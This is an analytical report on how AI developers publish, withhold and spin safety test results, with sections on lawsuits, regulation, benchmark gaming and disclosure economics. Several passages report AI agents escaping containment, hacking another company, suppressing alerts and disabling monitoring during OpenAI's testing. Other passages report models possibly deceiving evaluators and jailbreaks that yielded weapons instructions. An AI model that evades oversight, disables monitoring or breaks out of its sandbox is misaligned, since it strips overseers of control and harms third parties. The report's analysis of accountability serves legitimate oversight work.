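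The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. They were responding to danger rather than to a missing document or a broken promise. But if OpenAI had fully complied, it would also have had to stop some of the dangerous-capability tests whose results it publishes.

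OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company as the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

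The request was partly self-interested. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had already started paying for stronger controls, so a legal duty would make its rivals pay for them too. Kimura accepted that the rules might still be necessary. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not commit to monitoring models in training if the amendments failed, and that California's legislative session had only days left.

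### Published statements as evidence in court

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena covering a wider range of security incidents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

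The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, accuses OpenAI of misleading people about the safety of its testing and of letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rely on general laws much older than SB 53.

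Published statements matter most to the first claim. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If the state wins on this point, the court will be punishing OpenAI for a false assurance.

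California can win its nuisance claim without proving that the developer made a false statement. If it wins, a court will have held a developer responsible for dangerous testing itself. Of these American cases, this one comes closest to punishing a poor safety result, although California sued after an attack on a real company, not after a bad score in a system card.

California also uses OpenAI's disclosures as evidence of how dangerous its models are. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that their own company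 should fix such faults quickly, or that it should not write about them.

California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure, one of the state's most striking, did not come from publication. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases reported by OpenAI, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, what the company had published fell far short of what an investigator needed.

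OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. By mid-November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Florida's earlier suit, filed on June 1, also relies on published safety statements. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI's safety web page, which calls safety "core to our mission", and social media posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also objects that advertisements for help with farming, car repairs and healthcare do not warn people that ChatGPT can be wrong. The state contrasts this marketing with evidence that the chatbot is unreliable and has harmed users.

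These statements are promotional, and OpenAI could correct many of them by changing its advertising. But Florida's case covers more than misleading marketing. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists four claims of deceptive and unfair practices, one of fraudulent misrepresentation, two of negligence, two of product liability and one of public nuisance. The negligence and product-liability claims could make OpenAI liable for a dangerous product even if it had described the product accurately.

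Court orders could matter more than fines. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a four-week halt cost a developer $1 billion, as in the earlier example, the loss would equal 1,000 of the largest SB 53 penalties.

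### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself or through independent experts. If its evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market.

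The Commission can therefore act on a poor result even if the developer has published everything it promised. But the Commission would normally learn of the result from the full Model Report that developers send to its AI Office, so these powers mainly support confidential reporting. Publication could still help, because the act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the panel could draw on published tests.

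The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares this with the American penalties for a company that earns $50 billion a year. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty Florida is seeking. The figure of 100,000 violations is invented, because the total penalty in the two consumer-protection cases depends on how a court counts violations.

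| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Cost to a company earning $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or report, misleading statements, or breaking its own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation (0.002% of revenue) |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $250 million for 100,000 violations by one defendant (0.5%) |
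| Florida's deceptive-practices law | Deceptive or unfair business practices | $10,000 per violation | $1 billion for 100,000 violations (2%) |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the act's rules, or defying the Commission's demands | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion (3%) |

Only the European fine grows with the size of the company, and it is the most likely to exceed the cost of delaying a model. But by December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to establish a record of using them. A large maximum fine will not deter a developer that expects the Commission never to impose it.

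### Critics, journalists and people inside the industry

Specialist critics and journalists have influenced officials mainly by uncovering and publishing information. The Midas Project noticed the possible conflict between OpenAI's two documents, and a reporter then asked the attorney general's office about it. After the Hugging Face attack, journalists obtained details missing from OpenAI's first account, and 15 attorneys general quoted those details. Reuters reports that developers have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

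Criticism has less effect when no official follows it up. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. KQED reported this finding in July. These companies retreated from their promises even though they knew that outsiders were comparing them, but they might have retreated further without the ratings.

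Employees can do more than most outsiders because they know what their company has left out. A published framework gives an engineer a specific promise to cite when a manager wants to skip a safeguard. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so going to the authorities is less risky if the manager insists. In its complaint, California quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The quotation shows that staff can influence a public case, but the warning was about the industry's general direction and did not respond to a particular published result.

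Rival researchers can also learn from a published fault, even if nobody is punished for it. An engineer who reads how OpenAI's models escaped can check whether her own company's sandbox has the same weakness and fix it quickly. The Next Web reported that a Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider the breakouts were a wake-up call to make training environments more secure. Johnson similarly found that publicity about one dangerous workplace led others to improve, but that finding was based on measured injuries, while the evidence here is one employee's remark.

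The same employee doubted that pressure inside the industry would be enough. OpenAI had paused some of its training, but the employee thought only the leading companies were far enough ahead to slow down, and did not expect xAI to do so voluntarily. A researcher who can persuade colleagues to spend a week repairing a sandbox may still fail to persuade them to give up a month's lead over a competitor.

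### What legislators can learn

Publication may be useful even if no developer changes its behavior in response, because legislators can see where their rules fail. OpenAI may have released GPT-5.3-Codex just as it would have without a duty to publish. Legislators could still learn from the dispute that it is hard to make developers follow their own frameworks when those frameworks are unclear. They could then require developers to define each trigger for extra safeguards before testing a model.

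The Hugging Face attack exposed a different gap. Most of SB 53's public reporting duties apply when a model is released, but this attack came from a test inside OpenAI and involved an unreleased model. The Next Web reports Calvin's response to OpenAI's request to strengthen the law. He wrote that the idea of a model being dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI. Once legislators understand the problem, they can write a rule for every large developer, including those that have disclosed nothing.

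Officials seem to have learned from these events. In September a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models, citing the security incidents at several developers. Members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

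Most of these reactions, though, followed an attack rather than a published safety assessment. Legislators might have reacted the same way if OpenAI had never issued a system card, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Assessments are most valuable when they reveal a danger before it harms anyone, and there is much less evidence that legislators act on them at that stage.

Governments also need time and political agreement to act on published results. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed the weaker SB 53 a year later. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress remains deadlocked. Developers may release several generations of models before legislators turn a lesson from one of them into law.

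Legislators may also draw the wrong conclusion if only some companies disclose their failures. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed models escaping from containment. Meta disclosed a similar escape soon afterwards. A legislator who counted published incidents in July would have concluded that Meta's models were better contained than OpenAI's, when Meta might not have told anyone about its failures.

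## Choosing tests, thresholds and wording that favour the developer

A developer can publish a report on every model, on time, and still give customers and officials the wrong impression, because it usually chooses the tests, which results to include and how to describe them. The fifth premise holds only if improving a model is easier than making it look better by other means.

Suppose the developer whose model obeyed hidden instructions in 9% of tests wants a better figure without making the model any safer. It could do any of the following:

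- Choose easy tests, such as attacks that most models already resist.
- Run several tests and publish only the best result.
- Train the model to resist the attacks in a well-known test, but few others.
- Change the threshold, for example by promising to hold back models that fail 10% of the time instead of 5%.
- Describe an unclear result as reassuring, for example by reporting "no evidence" of a weakness after a test too small to find one.

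Each response can also have an innocent explanation. For example, a developer may retire a test because every recent model passes it, so it no longer distinguishes strong safeguards from weak ones. Outsiders can rarely prove a developer's motives, even though they can often document its actions.

### Easier tests and easier subjects

Testing safeguards with weak attacks makes a model look safe. If the format of a dangerous-capability test is too easy, it can hide an increase in danger because the old and new models both do well.

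OpenAI's report on its o3 model contains a documented example. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers how three developers reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge. One test asks a model to find faults in virology procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

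OpenAI probably did not choose the easier format to hide the difference. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report. OpenAI had also made another biology test harder by replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers, and it had explained that change clearly.

Developers can also choose which subjects to cover. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. It scores 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from after release, mostly by outsiders. Scores range from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. The developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and the outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

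The average scores of four large developers' release reports varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
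| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Reporting on some subjects has become less detailed. The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The score for reporting bias fell from 1.50 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the third. Some of these averages cover only a few models, and the mix of developers changed. But Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies too. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its latest.

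The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said their organisation played down bias because of the political climate. These anonymous remarks are unusually direct evidence that developers choose what to report partly to protect their reputations. Other gaps in reporting are easier to justify, because there are few reliable ways to measure privacy risks or the treatment of moderators.

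The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject and mostly kept peer-reviewed papers, which normally explain their methods. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether the test was sound. The study also left out areas such as biological weapons, so it can't show whether developers choose among catastrophic risks in the same way.

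### The best of several results

Publishing only the best result can mislead readers even if every test is fair. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10%, and its developer runs five equally valid tests. Each result has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which is about what chance alone would produce in a test of 100 attacks. The lowest of five such results is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the true rate. If the developer publishes only that one, the expected figure is:

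10% − (1.163 × 3 percentage points) ≈ 6.5%

The model has not changed. A competitor whose true rate is 8%, and who runs one test and publishes it, would usually look worse. The effect grows with the number of tests:

| Tests run | Expected lowest result | Chance that at least one result is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 39% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 62% |

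If the developer had promised to hold back any model with a failure rate above 5%, running 20 tests would give it a better than even chance of getting a result that appeared to allow release. Real tests often share flaws, which weakens this effect. If half the variance in the errors were common to all five tests, the expected lowest result would be about 7.5%.

Choosing favourable tests is also cheap. If each test cost $100,000, running four extra tests would cost $400,000, compared with $1 billion for the four-week delay in the earlier example. The main deterrent would be the risk of being found out.

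The best-known evidence of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena (also known as LM Arena), which ranks models by having users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of their models and could choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4.

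Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions but could not see their scores, so the private testing is documented, but it is only a suspicion that Meta published the version that scored highest by luck. Meta may also have found a version that users really preferred. Testing several models and choosing the best can improve the product, unlike testing one model several times and choosing the best result.

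To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site.

Arena, the organisation that runs the ranking, replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was due to chance. That is true, but a developer that can choose to publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance. Arena's objection about the size of the benefit is stronger. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation, but they state its results inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

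Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy of April 30, 2026 still lets any developer test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If the developer then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, just as repeating the lowest of the five safety tests would on average give 10% again. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and set a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time, but the policy includes neither change.

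### Training towards known tests

Llama 4 is also a documented example of training for a ranking. Arena said that the version Meta entered was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to its ranking.

Singh and colleagues tested how much this kind of training could help. They trained models on different mixtures of data, raising Chatbot Arena's share from 0 to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the live site. The experiment still shows that a developer can raise a test score substantially without a matching improvement elsewhere.

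Training a model to pass a safety test is harder to judge, because it can also make the model safer. If a tester finds a way to hijack an email assistant, the developer should train the model to resist it. But the published score is misleading if the model resists only the attacks it has seen and a criminal can succeed by rewording them. A bank comparing models should therefore ask for results on attacks that weren't used in training.

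When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can collect every question a tester sends, including new attacks. If an outside evaluator reuses its questions, the next model may do better partly because the developer has already seen them.

### Changed thresholds

Developers can also keep the same test but change what they do when a model does badly on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, originally committed the company to pausing development if a model became too capable for the protections then in place. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Under the new version, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The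 Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its old commitment. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that some models had come close to a threshold, and nobody could tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and to have outsiders review its risk reports.

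In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described this retreat, and similar ones by three other developers, as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns.

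Defenders of the change dispute that Anthropic broke a binding promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company changed some requirements "when inconvenient", but credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

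Anthropic openly weakened its commitment. Its complaint about ambiguous tests is credible, but ambiguity does not by itself justify removing the consequence of a poor result. It is a reason to write a clearer threshold or to assume the worst, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a high danger rating without definitive evidence. The argument about competitors is stronger, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But if Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals, outsiders can infer much less from a poor test result about what the company will do next. A weaker promise also reduces its legal risk under SB 53.

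Frequent revision makes promises harder to track, even when each change is reasonable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April 2 and July 8. Anthropic has posted marked-up copies of several revisions, so a determined reader can trace what changed. A customer comparing system cards from February and July would still need to check whether both cards referred to the same rules.

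### Reassuring descriptions of unclear results

Suppose a developer tries 20 attacks on the bank's email assistant and none succeeds. The developer could truthfully write that it found no evidence that attackers could take control. But a model that fails 10% of the time would still withstand all 20 attacks about one time in eight, so the test can't rule out a serious weakness. The developer could just as truthfully write that it tried 20 attacks and could not rule out a 10% failure rate, which would reassure readers much less.

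Leaving out a comparison can have a similar effect. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers saw a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test is unfair to them.

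Google's omission is documented, but the reason for it is unknown. The same report gave margins of error for the virology test, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports did not. This looks more like uneven reporting than a consistent effort to reassure readers.

Meta's report on Llama 4 was vaguer. According to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Meta said it had checked whether the model could automate cyberattacks but gave no figures and few details. Readers therefore could not tell how much danger Meta had found.

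A carefully worded safety assessment can still leave out important information. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026 about the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Anthropic was candid about its uncertainty in the system card, but someone who read only that document would have missed the more worrying conclusion.

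Developers appear to lose little by using vague wording. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone had tested it. Models with fuller documentation on safety and governance were no more popular, which gives no sign that users reward developers for explaining risks more fully. However, the researchers measured documentation by counting keywords, which is crude, and many of the models were not frontier models.

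### Three remedies

Before testing a model, a developer could publish the set of attacks, the scoring method, and the result that would make it delay the release. This would stop it from choosing the most favourable of five tests or moving the threshold after a bad result, and would give it less freedom to interpret an unclear one. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined stated concretely what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

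Anthropic did something similar for one safety goal. In February 2026 it promised to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, ahead of schedule. Readers can compare the claim with the original wording, although Anthropic judged its own success. Committing in advance also doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test, or from trying several in private before announcing one.

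A list of every test run would deal with selection more directly. If the developer in the earlier example published all five results, a reader could average them and expect to get 10%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. That average would be a better estimate than any single result.

It would be hard to make sure that the list of tests is complete. Engineers test a model constantly during training, and a duty to publish every informal check might lead them to do fewer. The list could cover only tests of the version the developer plans to release, and an auditor could compare it with the company's internal records. The coming Illinois audits would not include this comparison, because the act does not require such a list.

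Outsiders could also choose the tests, which is the best protection against easy ones. If they write new questions each time, the developer can't train on them beforehand. But outsiders have biases too. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that academic attack papers and developers' safety reports may both reflect selective reporting. A researcher who breaks a safeguard has a more publishable result than one who fails. Outside evaluators should therefore also list all their tests.

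These remedies work best together. An evaluator that the developer did not choose could register a set of new attacks with a regulator, run them all on the release version and publish every result. The developer could still describe the results favourably, but readers could check that description against the figures.

### What Evaluation Cards can detect

Software can find some problems from what developers have already published. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that gathers about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 tests. It checks whether a report gives the settings needed to repeat the test, how much of the expected documentation exists, who reported the result, and whether different reports of the same test agree.

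Of the results the tool checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same test, the developers supplied none of these settings, while the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average. Several organisations had reported directly comparable scores in only a small number of cases, and in just over half of those the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% cutoff. The tool does not account for chance variation, so some of these differences may be random.

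Evaluation Cards could help a reader notice when a developer has chosen an easier test. If OpenAI and SecureBio had both entered their virology results with full settings, the tool could have flagged the different formats. This works only when somebody else has run the same test on the same model, and 98.2% of model-test pairs have results from only one source.

The tool is much less useful against the other four responses. If a developer published only the 6.5% result from the earlier example, with all its settings, the card could look complete because readers couldn't tell from it that there were four worse results. The four checks also don't show whether the developer trained towards the test, weakened a threshold or described the result too favourably.

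Reuel and colleagues left out most decisions that developers make before or during a test, because these rarely leave a public trace. They included a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, which would help to expose selection, but the field was empty for every test in the collection.

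## Withholding results, publishing late and testing less

A developer that picks an easy test or describes a result favorably still gives its critics something to examine. It can avoid this scrutiny by withholding a bad result, publishing it after customers have decided, or never running the test. None of these costs much money, so *G*, the cost of looking good without improving, could be close to zero. But silence helps the developer only if readers don't hold it against the developer.

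### Why silence should give a developer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that a seller shouldn't benefit from withholding its test results. If buyers know that the seller has tested its product and could prove the result at no cost, but it doesn't, they will suspect that the result was bad.

Suppose developers' scores on an agreed safety test range evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume the average, which is 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they do, readers know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, so they lower their estimate for them to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish, and the estimate falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing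 to gain by publishing.

No government would need to require publication if withholding a result damaged a frontier AI developer as much as publishing the worst possible one. For that to happen, readers would have to know that a result exists, notice that it has not been published and care enough to judge the developer more harshly. The developer would also have to be able to publish cheaply and prove that the result was genuine.

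### When publishing costs more than it earns

Publishing a safety result takes staff time. It may also help attackers or rivals, and it gives critics and lawyers material to use. Let *c* be the total cost of publishing, and let *w* be what readers' good opinion is worth to the developer for each point of its score. If every developer below some score *t* stays silent, readers assume that a silent developer scores *t*/2. A developer that scores exactly *t* gains nothing either way:

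*wt* − *c* = *w*(*t*/2), so *t* = 2*c*/*w*

The amounts in this table are invented:

| Reward per point (*w*) | Cost of publishing (*c*) | Who stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | Developers below 10 |
| $500,000 | $5 million | Developers below 20 |
| $200,000 | $5 million | Developers below 50 |
| $200,000 | $10 million | Everybody |

In the third row, half the developers stay silent even though readers correctly work out that the silent ones average 25. They stay silent because readers don't care enough about the results to make publishing worthwhile. The evidence on purchases suggests that customers give developers little reward for safety results.

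Penalizing developers for not publishing has the same effect as reducing the cost of publishing. If a developer that publishes nothing expects to lose *s*, the cut-off becomes 2(*c* − *s*)/*w*. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation would lower the cut-off in the third row only from 50 to 40, even if the developer were certain to incur it. An equally certain penalty of $5 million would lower it to zero.

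Critics can raise or lower the cut-off. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project based its accusation on OpenAI's own system card, and a company that had published nothing would have been harder to accuse. If a careless report attracts more hostility than no report, developers have a reason to publish less. Critics who fault a company for an accident it disclosed should therefore also ask whether its rivals had the same accident and did not disclose it.

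### When readers can't tell whether a result exists

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unravelling can fail even when publishing is free. Some sellers have no information and can't prove it, so a seller with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

Let *q* be the share of developers that have run no test. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, every developer that has a result below this cut-off keeps it secret:

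100√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If a quarter of developers have run no test, those that have run it and scored below a cut-off of about 33 withhold their results. Half of all developers then publish nothing, and half of those are hiding a bad score. Even if only 1% have run no test, developers that score below about 9 can hide among them. Honest developers that never ran the test suffer too, because readers rate them the same as those hiding a bad score.

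This describes much of frontier AI. A reader who finds no biological weapons results in a system card may not know whether the developer skipped the test, ran it and withheld an unfavorable result, or had an outside evaluator run it under a contract that let the developer block the report. Anonymous results create a similar problem, because when AISI publishes how long it took to break several unnamed models, the developer of the weakest one doesn't have to explain its result.

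### When only the developer knows the cost

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, October 2026) combines the two explanations for silence. It assumes that publication costs differ between companies and that outsiders can't observe them. If every company has the same known cost, the model gives the cut-off based on *c* and *w*. If each company's cost is either zero or infinite, the model gives Dye's result, because an infinite cost is equivalent to having nothing to publish.

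They find that when results vary widely or costs are generally low, more uncertainty about costs leads to less disclosure. In the earlier example, with a reward of $1 million a point and a known cost of $5 million, 10% of developers stay silent. Now suppose that publishing costs three quarters of developers nothing and the rest $20 million, and readers can't tell which are which. The average cost is still $5 million, but 15% now stay silent. Readers rate a silent developer at 10 instead of 5 because it might be a good one protecting a valuable secret, and bad developers that stay silent benefit from the higher rating.

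Such doubt can arise when a developer cites security as its reason for withholding the details of a hacking test, because it may be keeping them from criminals or hiding a poor score.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that unravelling can lead every company to publish even when publishing has a moderate cost, contrary to the common belief that any cost must keep some companies silent. This can happen if very bad outcomes are common enough, because readers then think so poorly of silent companies that publishing is worth the money. The same could apply to AI if a regulator feared that a silent developer might have a catastrophically dangerous model, since other developers would then have a strong reason to prove that they did not. Most customers would not give developers such a strong reason, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

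Their approach also explains why companies sometimes publish bad news. They tested it on managers' forecasts of company earnings and found many more negative surprises than a model with a fixed disclosure cost can explain. Some managers evidently had little to lose by disclosing bad news, or expected to lose more by staying silent.

AI developers sometimes publish unfavourable results too. Bowen and colleagues found no safety tests in DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, but China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* found in the company's technical papers that jailbreaks had succeeded against DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system dealt with the problem, but China Media Project still obtained instructions for making anthrax and explosives when it tested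 the model through DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek therefore published the result without fully fixing the fault, so the disclosure does not prove that publication made the product safer.

### What Chinese developers have published

The largest count of unpublished safety results covers Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) attributes the figures to a Reuters report of October 9.

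SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the 857 releases (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The Indian Express adds that SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks, and ignored general statements that a developer had trained or evaluated a model for safety.

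The method makes the percentage lower than a reader might expect. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 releases include 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released eight sizes of a model and published a thorough safety report on only the largest would score 12.5%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count their versions differently. It also noted that a developer may have tested a model without publishing anything.

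There is no equivalent count for American developers, so this one can't show that Chinese developers disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish cards for major models, but a count that included every small version and every research model since 2021 would probably lower their percentages too. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That finding is more informative because it doesn't depend on how versions are counted.

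Chinese law gives developers little reason to publish such tests. SemiAnalysis says China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. The government's latest AI safety framework, published in September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

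Part of the risk of publishing in China is political. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes an example in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The developer Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a Chinese developer's silence is due to government rules and how much to bad results.

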